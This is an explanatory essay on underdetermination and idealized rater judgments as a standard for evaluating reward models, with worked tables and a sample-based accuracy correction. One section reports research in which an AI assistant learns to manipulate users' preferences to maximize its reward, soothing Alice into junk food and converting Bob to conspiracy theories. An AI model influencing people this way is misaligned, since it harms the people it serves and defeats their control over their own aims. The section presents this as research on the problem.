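Suppose a developer gives raters unlimited time, every relevant fact and good company to argue with. Two raters who began with the same outlook might still reach opposite labels because they read the material in a different order. This is underdetermination, which means that the idealizing conditions fail to fix a single verdict. The argument that it affects reward models goes like this:

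1. An idealized judgment depends on a stated list of conditions, such as unlimited time and complete information.
2. Many procedures satisfy any such list, because it leaves out details such as the order in which the rater learns things.
3. On some preference pairs, these procedures would lead the same rater to opposite verdicts.
4. For those pairs, nothing else makes one of the procedures the right one.
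5. So those pairs have no single idealized verdict, and a reward model can't be right or wrong about it.

People mostly dispute steps 3 and 4. Someone who holds only the evidence claim, that better conditions help reveal what the rater already wants, can often reject step 4. Fred wants the diamond, so a procedure that leads him to the wrong box has failed. The argument is much stronger against the constitution claim, which makes the procedure's result right by definition.

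### The same arguments in a different order

Suppose a user asks whether to tell their frail father that an old friend has died. A rater compares reply A, which recommends telling him, with reply B, which recommends keeping it from him. The rater starts undecided, at 0 on a scale where positive numbers favor A, and then reads two equally strong arguments, one for honesty and one for kindness. Each argument moves the rater 3 points toward the reply it supports if read first, but only 1 point if read second, when the rater has a view to defend.

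| Order of reading | After the first argument | After the second | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty, then kindness | +3 | +2 | A |
| Kindness, then honesty | −3 | −2 | B |

The rater has the same information at the end of both rows.

More time might not help. Suppose the rater keeps rereading the two arguments in turn, and each reading has a third of the effect of the one before. A rater who starts with honesty ends up at

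3 − 1 + 1/3 − 1/9 + … = 3 / (1 + 1/3) = 2.25

and one who starts with kindness ends up at −2.25, however long they continue. A different way of thinking could remove the effect. If the rater put the arguments side by side and gave them equal weight, both orders would end at 0, but that is a tie and still doesn't pick a reply.

The order matters only when the arguments are fairly evenly matched. If the honesty argument is s times as strong as the other, the rater ends at 3s − 1 after reading it first and at s − 3 after reading it second. Both numbers are positive when s is above 3 and negative when s is below 1/3. Between those values, the order decides. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that underdetermination is mostly a problem for close calls. (Order effects do survive at least a minute or two of reflection, as the philosophers who judged the runaway boxcar showed.)

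### Three ways to choose a procedure

A defender of idealized judgments could reply that one procedure is the best. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith considers three ways to identify it and finds problems with each.

One way to choose a procedure is to look for the one that is best for anybody, whatever the person thinks about procedures. Carlsmith finds full information the most attractive candidate, because someone who has it can't learn anything more from the world. But people could end up with different values depending on how they became fully informed. Full information also wouldn't settle how to weigh honesty against kindness, just as it didn't settle SuperReasoner's choice between cake and fruit.

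The defender can add conditions, such as empathy, vivid imagination or making the decision in "a cool hour", though Carlsmith asks why the hour should be cool rather than hot. Each condition favors some verdicts over others, so choosing conditions relies on a value judgment. Reflective equilibrium similarly leaves open how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition about a case. One suggestion is to use whatever balance works in science, where people can check the answers, but simplicity may work in physics because the physical world happens to be simple, which is no reason to expect values to be simple.

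A second way is to use the procedure the person actually favors. If a rater trusts their own judgment most after a night's sleep, the developer waits until morning. Carlsmith has three objections:

- People can be torn about procedures too, and may favor a different one depending on what they've read or had for breakfast.
- It gives a person's views about procedures power over all their other views. Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer and also wishes she didn't want this. Both are desires, so someone has to explain why the second should win.
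- It makes people infallible about procedures. Someone can endorse a way of thinking, find that it would make them give up something they cherish, and reasonably blame the way of thinking.

The third way is to use the procedure the person would favor if they were idealized. This is circular, because we'd first have to know how to idealize them. Carlsmith compares it to telling a group that can't agree on a voting rule to vote on one using the best rule. We could instead require only that a procedure leads people to endorse it afterward, but brainwashing could pass that test. Both rows of the table could pass it too, because a rater who ends up favoring honesty may well think that honesty was the natural place to start.

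Adding more checks doesn't help either. Suppose ten copies of a person think for a thousand years while another ten check every step. Carlsmith asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies or a billion years, and finds no natural place to stop.

These problems are serious for anyone who wants a procedure to define the right answer, but they matter less to a developer who only wants something better than quick labels. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay, evidently Christiano, similarly calls idealization a useful heuristic that doesn't work as a definition. The commenter suggests proceeding in small steps, with the person trusting each step as a basis for choosing the next, but concedes that even simple steps involve value judgments because they can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

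### Comparing whole lives

People also ask chatbots about choices that would change who they are, such as whether to have a child or join a monastery. Full information about these choices would seem to include what each life is like to live. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that nobody could use such information in the way the theory needs. (This was fifteen years before he defended idealization against Enoch.)

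His argument relies on the claims that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. A rater comparing two jokes about the same thing faces a similar problem on a small scale, because hearing one joke first can change how funny the other seems.

If the ideal judge lived every possible life in turn and remembered them all, the tenth would feel quite different from how it would feel to someone who had known no other. The judge could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. According to crazy88, the pseudonymous co-author of a post on Sobel's paper, Sobel has two objections to this version. Suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it, so the judge could misjudge it. The process might also drive the judge insane.

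Sobel's "too many voices" objection is the closest to underdetermination. A person's outlook changes over time, so their fully informed self may give different advice at different times. Preferring the advice from one time seems arbitrary, and combining the advice requires a rule for weighing one view against another.

The philosopher Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) explains it with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of "resolute obtuseness". To appreciate either life fully, someone must already be a certain sort of person. A judge who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they would have no independent personality with which to prefer one. Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't show such a judge is impossible. He also thinks her objection doesn't apply if "full information"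 means only what the person is capable of knowing.

Sobel's critics mostly argue that the ideal judge need not be perfect. *Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of his argument, points out that the argument assumes a judge who must never make a mistake. If the judge can make some mistakes, partial knowledge of each life may be enough. A comment in *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV*, evidently by Yudkowsky, questions whether living a life is the best way to judge it. The commenter says that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give it to him. He would rather have possible futures judged by his present values.

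crazy88 and a co-author propose a parliament. A computer would simulate versions of the person from different times and along different paths, and some of them would vote and trade until they reached a decision. This does produce one verdict, but the result could depend on which versions get seats and how they vote. The designer of the parliament therefore faces Carlsmith's problem again.

This matters little for two summaries of a news article, since a rater can read both without becoming a different person. It does matter for the replies about the monastery, because there may be no better reply if some informed versions of the user would be glad they went and others would be glad they didn't.

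### Telling values from errors

A developer can't avoid choosing a procedure by calculating, from behavior alone, the verdict people would give without their errors. The calculation requires knowing both what people want and where they go wrong. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behavior isn't enough to work this out, even with a preference for simple explanations.

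They divide a person into two parts. The reward R is what the person wants. The planner p turns those wants into behavior and includes every bias and slip. The person's behavior π is then

p(R) = π

An observer sees only π, and many different pairs of p and R produce it. Suppose a rater always picks the longer answer.

| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses | Verdict without errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
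| Long answers | Perfectly | The longer answer |
| Short answers | Always picks the opposite | The shorter answer |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit | None |
| Accurate answers | Mistakes length for accuracy | The more accurate answer |

All four explanations predict the same label for every pair, so collecting more labels of this kind can't distinguish between them. A reward model that predicts the rater's choices perfectly would be equally consistent with all four.

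The observer might then choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both p and R. Any such program must be long enough to reproduce the person's behavior. Once it does that, a little extra code is enough to describe someone who wants to do exactly what they do, someone who always does the opposite of what they want, or someone who wants nothing. These three explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. A realistic one has to describe human values and human biases separately, so it is probably longer. (They prove the first part and argue informally for the second.)

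The result covers everything a person would do in any situation, including how they'd react to new information. Suppose a rater changes their label after learning that the longer answer is wrong. This most naturally suggests that they wanted accuracy and have corrected a mistake, but it also fits someone who wants long answers and gives in when corrected. A developer could therefore know the rater's verdict J(x, c) under every possible c and still not know which c removes the errors.

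Almost everyone would choose the natural reading, and they'd very likely be right, but they would be relying on an assumption, such as that people usually stand by what they say after learning a relevant fact. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer can't get such assumptions from behavior. This matters little when a rater has missed an invented sentence, because nearly everyone makes the same assumption. It is a bigger problem in the case of the father and his friend, where one person may see a rater's tenderness as a bias and another as what the rater values most. The theorem limits what an observer can infer from behavior, but it doesn't show that people have no values to find.

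### Ratings with no settled preference behind them

Some raters may have no earlier preference for deliberation to correct. People form a constructed preference while answering a question, and it depends on how the question is asked. In a well-known example, people choose option A over option B but give B the higher number when they rate both on a scale. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the ratings used in RLHF reflect constructed preferences, and that others reflect no preference at all.

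When the same person rated two very similar items on a 100-point scale, a difference of 15 points or more counted as a conflict. Conflicts occurred in 136 of 683 cases (19.9%) in PRISM, a set of ratings of chatbot replies, and in 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is.

The PluriHarms figure overstates inconsistency. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those one prompt was more harmful, so raters should have scored it higher. Inconsistency was still high for the other three pairs, which differed only in wording, with 29.2% of the scores more than 15 points apart and 16.7% more than 30 apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

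Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 PRISM cases in which someone had given conflicting scores to identical exchanges. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

| Classification | Cases (of 44) |
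| --- | --- |
| No real preference, as with the greeting | 25 |
| Constructed preference, as with the role model | 14 |
| Confusion or carelessness | 4 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 |

This table is weak evidence of how common each type is. The sample is very small and includes only cases that were already inconsistent, so 25 of 44 doesn't mean that 57% of all ratings have no preference behind them. The categories also overlap. Ghafouri and colleagues say that having no preference and constructing one differ mainly in whether the content gives a person anything to have a preference about, so it is unsurprising that all the conflicts over generic content were classified as having no preference.

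Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The more consistent raters gave higher harm scores. This could mean that careful people see more harm, but someone who gives almost everything a score near 100 will also look very consistent.

*Aligning to Illusions* tested whether people would notice if their choice was reversed. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, described it as their choice, and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants didn't point out the switch in 91% of the 200 cases. One participant had picked an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as accurate, although it said Lucifer is a planet.

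The paper calls this a "preference construction problem". That reading is plausible, but participants saw only one answer on the second page, so they may have forgotten their choice or trusted the website. Participants who noticed the switch but politely said nothing also counted as having missed it. By the end, 40% of participants had shown some awareness that something was wrong.

The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is more direct, because nobody tried to mislead the raters. Ten people compared pairs of answers to their own questions, then compared the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better". This fits the idea that close judgments are the least stable, but with so few cases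 the difference could easily be chance. Some of the people who changed their answer may have changed it only to "about the same".

These quick labels show that some raters have no stable preference when they answer, but a person who is undecided today might reach the same firm view however they went about deliberating carefully. Step 3 of the argument needs evidence that different ways of deliberating carefully lead to different views. To test this, researchers could give raters a week with the same material, randomly vary the order in which they receive it, and check whether the groups' views are closer together at the end of the week than after the first hour.

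### Where careful procedures agree

Careful procedures probably do lead raters to the same verdict on most factual questions, because the raters are responding to the same facts. The unhurried readers in the reading test mostly agreed on such questions. A rater who runs a program and sees it crash will mark it as broken, whichever review they read first.

It is much less clear that procedures agree about values. Michael Smith expects fully rational people to agree because he thinks a rational justification is one that others could also accept. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, doubts this. One person prefers Renaissance painting because it fits the values they grew up with, and another prefers modern painting for the same kind of reason. Even if they knew everything about each other and reasoned without fault, they would still disagree. Smith could reply that a proper justification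 can't appeal to values just because they are one's own. Adler thinks people can reasonably accept or reject this requirement.

Some questions may have a settled answer even if others don't. As Carlsmith points out, there are bald people even though nobody can say exactly how little hair makes someone bald. He doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if those selves disagree about other things. Likewise, no careful procedure is likely to favor a reply that mocks the father for grieving.

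### Scoring only the verdicts that hold up

A developer could still use the idealized standard by treating a verdict as correct only if every acceptable procedure leads to it. Pairs of responses on which the procedures disagree would then have no correct answer.

Adler formalizes this idea by asking how a set of ideal advisors could determine which options are morally better when the advisors disagree. Roughly, the resulting ranking must contain no cycles, respect any view all the advisors share, give each advisor equal weight, and compare two options only by how the advisors rank those two. If there are at least three options and the advisors could have any combination of rankings, the only rule that meets these requirements is that one option is at least as good as another exactly when every advisor ranks it at least as high. If two advisors rank a pair in opposite ways, the options are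 therefore "noncomparable" rather than equally good.

Suppose the advisors are three careful procedures that one rater might follow, and they rank three replies like this:

| Procedure | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three procedures put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. A majority vote would therefore produce a cycle, as with Francene's vacations. Adler's rule avoids this by leaving all three replies unranked.

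To score a reward model this way, the developer lists the acceptable procedures, keeps only the pairs on which they all give the same label, and calculates the model's accuracy on those. Suppose two acceptable orders of reading give the same label on 60 of 100 pairs and different labels on the other 40. Model 1 matches 51 of the 60 agreed labels. On the 40 disputed pairs, it matches the first order 30 times and the second 10 times. Model 2 matches 54 of the agreed labels, and on the disputed pairs it matches each order 20 times.

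| Standard | Pairs scored | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First order only | 100 | 81% | 74% |
| Second order only | 100 | 61% | 74% |
| Pairs on which both orders agree | 60 | 85% | 90% |

A developer who happened to use the first order would choose model 1, but its lead comes entirely from pairs whose labels depend on the order. Model 2 is better on the pairs that have a firm answer.

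The developer has to publish the list of procedures and the share of pairs that remain along with the accuracy, because any procedure on the list can rule out a pair. Adding a procedure can only remove pairs, and a single silly one could remove nearly all of them. A list of almost identical procedures would keep nearly everything. The developer still has to decide which procedures are acceptable, which raises Carlsmith's problem again, but in a milder form, because people who can't agree whether a cool hour is better than a vivid imagination may still agree to put both on the list. Agreement among procedures, like agreement among raters, doesn't guarantee truth.

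*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a rough version of this method. Because "slightly better" verdicts had proved unstable, the researchers tested their reward model only on clear preferences. That left 291 of the 821 usable judgments, and the model predicted 72.8% of them. People repeated a similar share of their strong preferences after three days, 74%, so part of the model's remaining error may come from unstable labels. A strong first preference is only a rough sign of a stable one, so repeating more of the comparisons would have been a better way to choose test pairs, though it would have cost more.

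The method's main weakness is that it leaves out the disputed pairs. These probably include many moral questions and most choices between goldfish poems, which are among the tasks where developers most need human ratings. Model 2 could favor the more flattering reply on all 40 disputed pairs and still score 90%. The labels on these pairs can also still do harm in training, even if the test drops them. When *Aligning to Illusions* reversed 30% of the training labels for its smaller model, reversing the closest calls changed 40% of the model's verdicts, while reversing the clearest cases changed only 23%.

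The reward model still has to score the disputed pairs, and the developer could require the two scores in each pair to be close. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of less than 1.1 points means neither reply has more than a 75% chance of being preferred. But close scores can also mean that two replies are equally good, and a system that shows only its highest-scoring answer will choose between them on even a tiny gap. It would probably be better to give the user with the frail father the case for each choice, or to ask what the father would have wanted.

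## Does the considered verdict still speak for the person?

Suppose every careful procedure would lead the rater to prefer the reply that keeps the friend's death from the frail father. A rater who favors honesty today could still ask why they should defer to that single considered verdict. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith describes a friend who worried that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, and who seemed to assume that he would then have to accept Voldemort's values as his own.

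There is little doubt that the considered verdict represents the rater when it only corrects a mistake. A rater who learns that a citation is fake gives up the old label because it doesn't serve what they wanted. The doubt is more serious when the process that improves the rater's judgment also changes what they want.

### Goods that leave a person cold

Railton, who invented Lonnie and his advisor, wrote in *Facts and Values* (1986) that whatever is intrinsically valuable for someone must connect with something that person would find at least somewhat "compelling or attractive", though perhaps only if they were thinking rationally and knew the facts. He thought an idea of someone's good that lacked this connection would be "intolerably alienated".

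In *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, Fanciullo gives the example of Ann, whose job is tedious, whose family manipulates her and whose religion shames her. It would be absurd to tell Ann that these things are good for her. Many philosophers take Railton to mean that a person must value the thing itself for it to be good for her. Fanciullo thinks this requirement is too strong, because some things are good for babies and cats even though they can't value anything in that sense. On Fanciullo's weaker reading, the person only needs some positive feeling in connection with the thing.

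On either reading, the allowance for people who aren't yet rational or well informed matters a lot. If it is enough for an idealized Ann to feel the attraction, a theory could meet the constraint by changing her until she likes her job.

Railton's advisor seems designed to prevent this, because the advisor says what he would want in the actual person's place, not what he wants for himself. Railton points out that A-plus, who already has all the information, has no use for more but might well want A to seek some. Asking what A-plus would want in A's place therefore excludes wants that make sense only for someone who knows everything. This approach also works well for Lonnie. He finds clear liquids distasteful but wants to settle his stomach, so the advice to drink them serves something he already cares about.

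It doesn't filter out values that the advisor picked up while becoming informed. Suppose full information would turn an altruist into an egoist. The egoist could take account of all the altruist's circumstances and still advise him to keep his money. Railton sees part of this problem. He says A-plus may be psychologically unable to set his own desires aside, and that informing a person may disturb the interests we are trying to measure. He calls for a "perturbation theory" to allow for the disturbance. But to make that correction, we need some idea of what the person's interests were beforehand, which is easier to establish for Lonnie's stomach than for a half-formed view about honesty.

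Connie Rosati went further, arguing, as Norlin reports, that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. According to Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, she also held that our informed selves' judgments have no authority over us, partly because people can have ideals that conflict with their current motives. Beaulieu replies that those ideals can count as current motives. This reply helps with an impatient rater who wishes they were patient, because the patient self's label fits an ideal the rater already has, but not with a rater who has never wanted to be anything like their informed self.

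### Galaxy Joe

Carlsmith thinks a fully informed self would be more like a god than like the better-read version of themselves that people usually imagine, since no human brain could hold all that information. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy.

Galaxy Joe shows the original Joe his ideal world. Tiny mirror-like machines bounce light around in enormously complex patterns, computing something Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it's a bit like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and admits it probably isn't conscious. Joe could create this world or one full of happy puppies. He likes the puppies, but Galaxy Joe tells him gravely that choosing them would be a ridiculous mistake.

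The machines might meet the letter of Railton's constraint, because Joe would find them compelling if he were fully aware. But the actual Joe is as unmoved by them as Ann is by her job. Carlsmith also asks whether someone deciding whether to euthanize their dog should consult a galaxy-brained version of the dog. Most people would think such a creature had very little to do with the dog, and it isn't obvious why humans are different.

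The case is an objection to assuming that a rater's verdict keeps gaining authority the more we idealize the rater. It doesn't apply to ordinary considered labels, because nothing like this happens to a rater who spends an hour with a search engine. Carlsmith himself puts a lot of trust in a more modest advisor, a "ghost" of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time but can't understand anything he couldn't, and he trusts it partly because it is so limited.

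### A book that converts its readers

A process can change someone's values without making them smarter. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert them too. They could see the book as brainwashing or as showing them a more compelling way to live, and after reading it they would certainly take the second view.

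He gives a similar example of a machine that produces bliss. People who spend time in it come to think that nothing is better, because it rewards their brains so strongly. Travel, good food and romance also work by rewarding the brain, so it's hard to call the machine's method illegitimate in itself.

People's aims are not written down anywhere, so it is hard to tell whether someone has learned something or been changed. Carlsmith compares people with Clippy, an imaginary robot with an instruction to maximize paperclips. A programmer could give Clippy more knowledge, check that the instruction was still the same, and conclude that any new behavior came from learning.

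A substitute is to ask what would reverse the change. A rater who marks an answer down because they believe a citation is fake should mark it back up on learning that it is real. The converted altruist has no such belief to correct. This check is only rough, because some experiences teach people something without giving them a new fact. Someone who tastes pineapple for the first time and loves it has learned something, but no factual correction would reverse the change.

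Philosophers have also suggested more general tests for whether a change is legitimate.

**Would the process have been as persuasive with different content?** If a fiery speaker could have convinced a listener of anything, that counts against what the listener now believes. Carlsmith notes that this test condemns too much. It would count against people's attachment to their hometown, since they would have grown attached to a different one if they had been raised there. The test also fails to flag a novel that converts people because of what it says. And people usually distrust the speaker because his power to persuade doesn't depend on whether his claims are true. Someone who thinks the idealized verdict makes an output right can't use that reason, because on their view there is no separate truth for the verdict to match.

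One test is whether the person would have agreed beforehand to the process that produced the verdict. *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* observes that conditioning someone without their knowledge can give them desires that seem alien, but that the same techniques often don't have this effect when the person chooses them. Its example is Hansel, who decides he'd like to be less distractible at work. But people can consent to bad processes. Carlsmith mentions those who would happily stare at a hypnotic pattern of pixels, or lock in their present beliefs and stay ignorant permanently. People can also refuse good processes, as a bigot might refuse to meet the people he dislikes because he suspects it would soften him.

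**Would they endorse it afterward?** Brainwashing can pass this test, as the last section noted, because it can include approval of the brainwashing.

| Change | Any content would have worked | Consent beforehand | Endorsement afterward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater learns that a citation is fake | No | Yes | Yes |
| Altruist reads the novel | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Viewer stares at pixels that can instill any value | Yes | From some people | Yes |
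| Child grows attached to a hometown | Largely | Too young to give it | Yes |

The last column has the same entry in every row, so endorsement afterward doesn't distinguish between these cases. Consent is the best test, since the citation passes it and the novel is doubtful. But it lets the person veto the considered verdict using their present judgment, which more time, information and deliberation were supposed to improve.

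### Rewards that the AI can influence

An AI system that learns from people's later approval has an incentive to change those people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant is rewarded for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does, so it learns to help her eat badly without guilt. Alice ends up truly satisfied with a result that would have horrified her at the start.

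Their mathematical model adds one thing to the standard picture of an AI choosing actions step by step. Let θ be the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for an action depends on θ, and the action can change θ. A developer who wants to add up the rewards therefore has to choose which θ does the judging. If the final one judges everything, the total over H steps is

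U_final = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_H)

where sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the AI's action and θ_H is the person's state of mind at the end.

Another character, Bob, shows how much the choice matters. The AI can show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. As he is now, he rates each such step at −100. Once converted, he rates it at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, three steps of conspiracy theories come out like this:

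| Who does the judging | Conspiracy theories | Doing nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at each step | +100 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +300 | 0 |

Under final judgment, converting Bob raises the score even if there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues think that standard RLHF resembles this case, because raters judge an answer after reading it, and the answer can influence them through flattery, an air of authority or what it leaves out. Hindsight ratings have the same problem. In the shopping experiment, the researchers fixed what each customer needed, so a chatbot could do well only by meeting that need, but with real customers it could also do well by teaching them to want whatever was in stock.

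Giving the starting self all the authority isn't safe either. If Bob begins as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy by his initial preferences is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he stops believing. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet even though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though Derek the poet hates the life, rating it at −10 per step.

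They classify Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as a "privileged reward", which means evaluating everything by one chosen θ. They see nothing wrong with this if θ is chosen well, but the model doesn't determine which θ to choose. Bob's numbers would equally fit a child who hates piano lessons and comes to love them, and in that case most people would side with the later self.

One of their own proposals avoids choosing. It allows a policy only if every possible θ rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

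EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

where EU_θ is the total reward that θ would expect. This resembles scoring only the labels on which all careful procedures agree, with a person's possible selves in place of the procedures. It has the same drawback, since for Bob the only policy that passes is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits bad influence or is too cautious to be much use. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this.

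### Endorsement by the final self

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn endorsement into a formal requirement. They write τ for everything that happens between the person and the system, including changes in the person's beliefs and preferences, and θ_T for the person's preferences at the end. D_refl measures how much the person would then prefer some readily available alternative to what happened. The system may act only in ways that keep this below a set tolerance:

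D_refl(τ; θ_T) < ε

The system can make D_refl small by giving the person a course of events they have good reason to approve of, or by changing their final standards, θ_T, until they approve of what they got. Suppose D_refl is the gap between the best available total and the actual one. By the converted Bob's standards, three steps of conspiracy theories are the best he could have had, so the gap is zero. By his original standards, the gap is 300. The formula uses only Bob's final standards, so it can't distinguish between the two ways of making D_refl small.

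Kanwal and Tran also require that the system not increase factual error in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. That would probably rule out Bob's conspiracy theories, but it wouldn't rule out the novel, which contains nothing false. To limit the novel's effect, they would need another of their conditions, which caps how far the system may move a person's preferences. This cap treats a conversion to egoism the same as an equally large conversion to kindness. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the tolerances and measures are still to be chosen, and that choosing them involves value judgments.

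### Harsher votes on the same models

Raters' standards can also shift without anyone trying to shift them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people write a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". The votes date from May 2023 to August 2024 and cover pairs of models whose versions never changed.

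For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1% over the whole period. In the 14 pairs with enough votes in both years, it rose every time, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. New people arriving with higher standards explain part of this, since first-time voters were harsher the later they arrived. But the same voters also became harsher on the same pairs, by 2.30 points a month. (The study identifies voters by network address, so some of these "voters" may be households or offices.)

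The voters wrote their own prompts, so they judged different answers from the same models. Harder prompts could therefore produce the same pattern. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for each prompt's language, subject and difficulty, the rise barely shrank, to 1.63 points. But the records contain no text, so the researchers couldn't compare votes on identical prompts.

They describe a vote with a simple rule. A voter chooses "both are bad" when

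max(q_a, q_b) < r

where q_a and q_b are the quality the voter sees in each answer and r is the lowest quality they will accept. Voters can become harsher because r rises, or because they look more closely and notice flaws they used to miss, which lowers q. If it's the second, the later verdict is wiser by the voter's own standards. If it's the first, the voter simply wants more than before, and neither verdict is a mistake. The votes can't separate these explanations. Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws: if later voters catch more of the flaws, they are looking more closely.

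The most plausible cause is that people had grown used to better AI. By August 2024 a typical model on the site would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers about as often as at the start (20.6%, compared with 19.4%). But the models improved at an almost steady rate, so anything else that changed steadily over those months could also be responsible.

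For ordinary preference pairs, the drift may not matter much. In 2024, among votes that picked a winner, the share that went to the stronger model showed no trend, as we would expect if standards rise equally for both answers, because a reward model uses only the difference between two scores. The drift matters when developers ask whether an answer is good enough. "Acceptable" labels from 2023 and 2024 reflect different standards, and a developer who prefers the 2024 label just because it's newer assumes that voters became wiser.

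Chen and colleagues estimated the drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, which cut the average monthly rise for a model from 1.40 points to 0.19. They don't think developers should always subtract the drift, since people's needs may really have grown. They recommend reporting both a fixed standard and a current one.

### Short steps and the right to refuse

A defender of considered verdicts can reply that nobody has to leap from Joe to galaxy Joe. A person could take the small steps that Christiano evidently suggested in his comment on Carlsmith's essay, approving each one before taking it. Carlsmith agrees that it would be reasonable to defer to the result over his present self. Approving each step beforehand is better than endorsing it afterward, because the step hasn't yet changed the self who approves it.

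But approving each step in a long chain doesn't guarantee that the person at the start would approve of the person at the end. Suppose someone's views lie on a scale from 0 to 100, and they will approve any change of up to 5 points. Ten approved steps can take them from 20 to 70, and the person at 20 might be appalled by the person at 70. Christiano also concedes in the comment that the method loses much of its value once a few steps have fixed the most obvious problems. Labeling projects could probably stop there, because most of their obvious problems are things like unread sources.

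Kanwal and Tran's cap on influence could stop a long chain. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the person's expected preferences with the system and their expected preferences under some baseline, such as no system or, in education, a human tutor. The cap has two parts:

Δ(t) < δ at every step, and Σ Δ(t) ≤ B

They present δ as a limit on the speed of change. As written, it limits how far the person may be from the baseline at any moment, so it would allow a sudden jump of almost δ but would stop ten small steps from adding up to a large change. The limit B, oddly, can rule out lasting changes that the person welcomes. A lasting change of 2 units uses up a budget of 50 after 25 steps, so a chatbot that gave someone a lifelong love of poetry would eventually break the rule, even if the person were delighted with the change.

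Carlsmith tells his friend that he can refuse to be Voldemort. "Your counterfactual self does not bind you", he writes. What someone would value under certain conditions is one more fact for them to respond to, and they can take advice from their idealized selves without having to obey it. A labeling project could follow this by showing raters the considered label and the reasons for it, then letting them keep their own label.

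A right to refuse suits questions about the rater's own tastes and values, but not questions of fact, because whether a program crashed doesn't depend on what the rater believes. It also doesn't protect someone who has already been changed. The converted Bob would turn down any correction, and so would the altruist who has finished the novel. To protect them, the right has to apply before the change, when they can still decline to read the book. But a developer who lets raters decline will collect some labels from altruists who have never faced the best case against altruism.

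## Can the considered verdict be measured or approximated?

A developer who adopts the idealized judgment as the standard has to approximate it, because no labels for it exist. They could collect considered labels on a small sample of pairs, give raters AI help with some of the thinking, or have a model predict what raters would conclude. All of these leave some error, and the developer needs a way to estimate its size.

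### Correcting the score with a random sample

Suppose a reward model matches 78% of 10,000 quick labels. The developer picks 400 of those pairs at random and pays for considered labels on them. On these 400 pairs the model matches 80% of the quick labels and 71% of the considered ones, and the two kinds of label differ on 20% of the pairs. The developer can then correct the score for the whole set:

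1. Find the change on the sample: 71 − 80 = −9 points.
2. Apply it to the full score: 78 − 9 = 69%.
3. Measure how much the change varies between pairs. A pair counts as +1 if the model matches only the considered label, −1 if it matches only the quick label, and 0 otherwise. The labels differ on 80 pairs, and the model lost 36 matches overall (from 320 to 284), so 22 pairs count as +1 and 58 as −1. The variance is 0.20 − 0.09² = 0.192.
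4. Divide by the sample size, 0.192 / 400 = 0.00048, and add the small uncertainty in the 78%, which is 0.78 × 0.22 / 10,000 = 0.00002. The square root of the total is 0.022, so the standard error is about 2.2 points.

The model's accuracy on considered labels is therefore probably between 65% and 73%.

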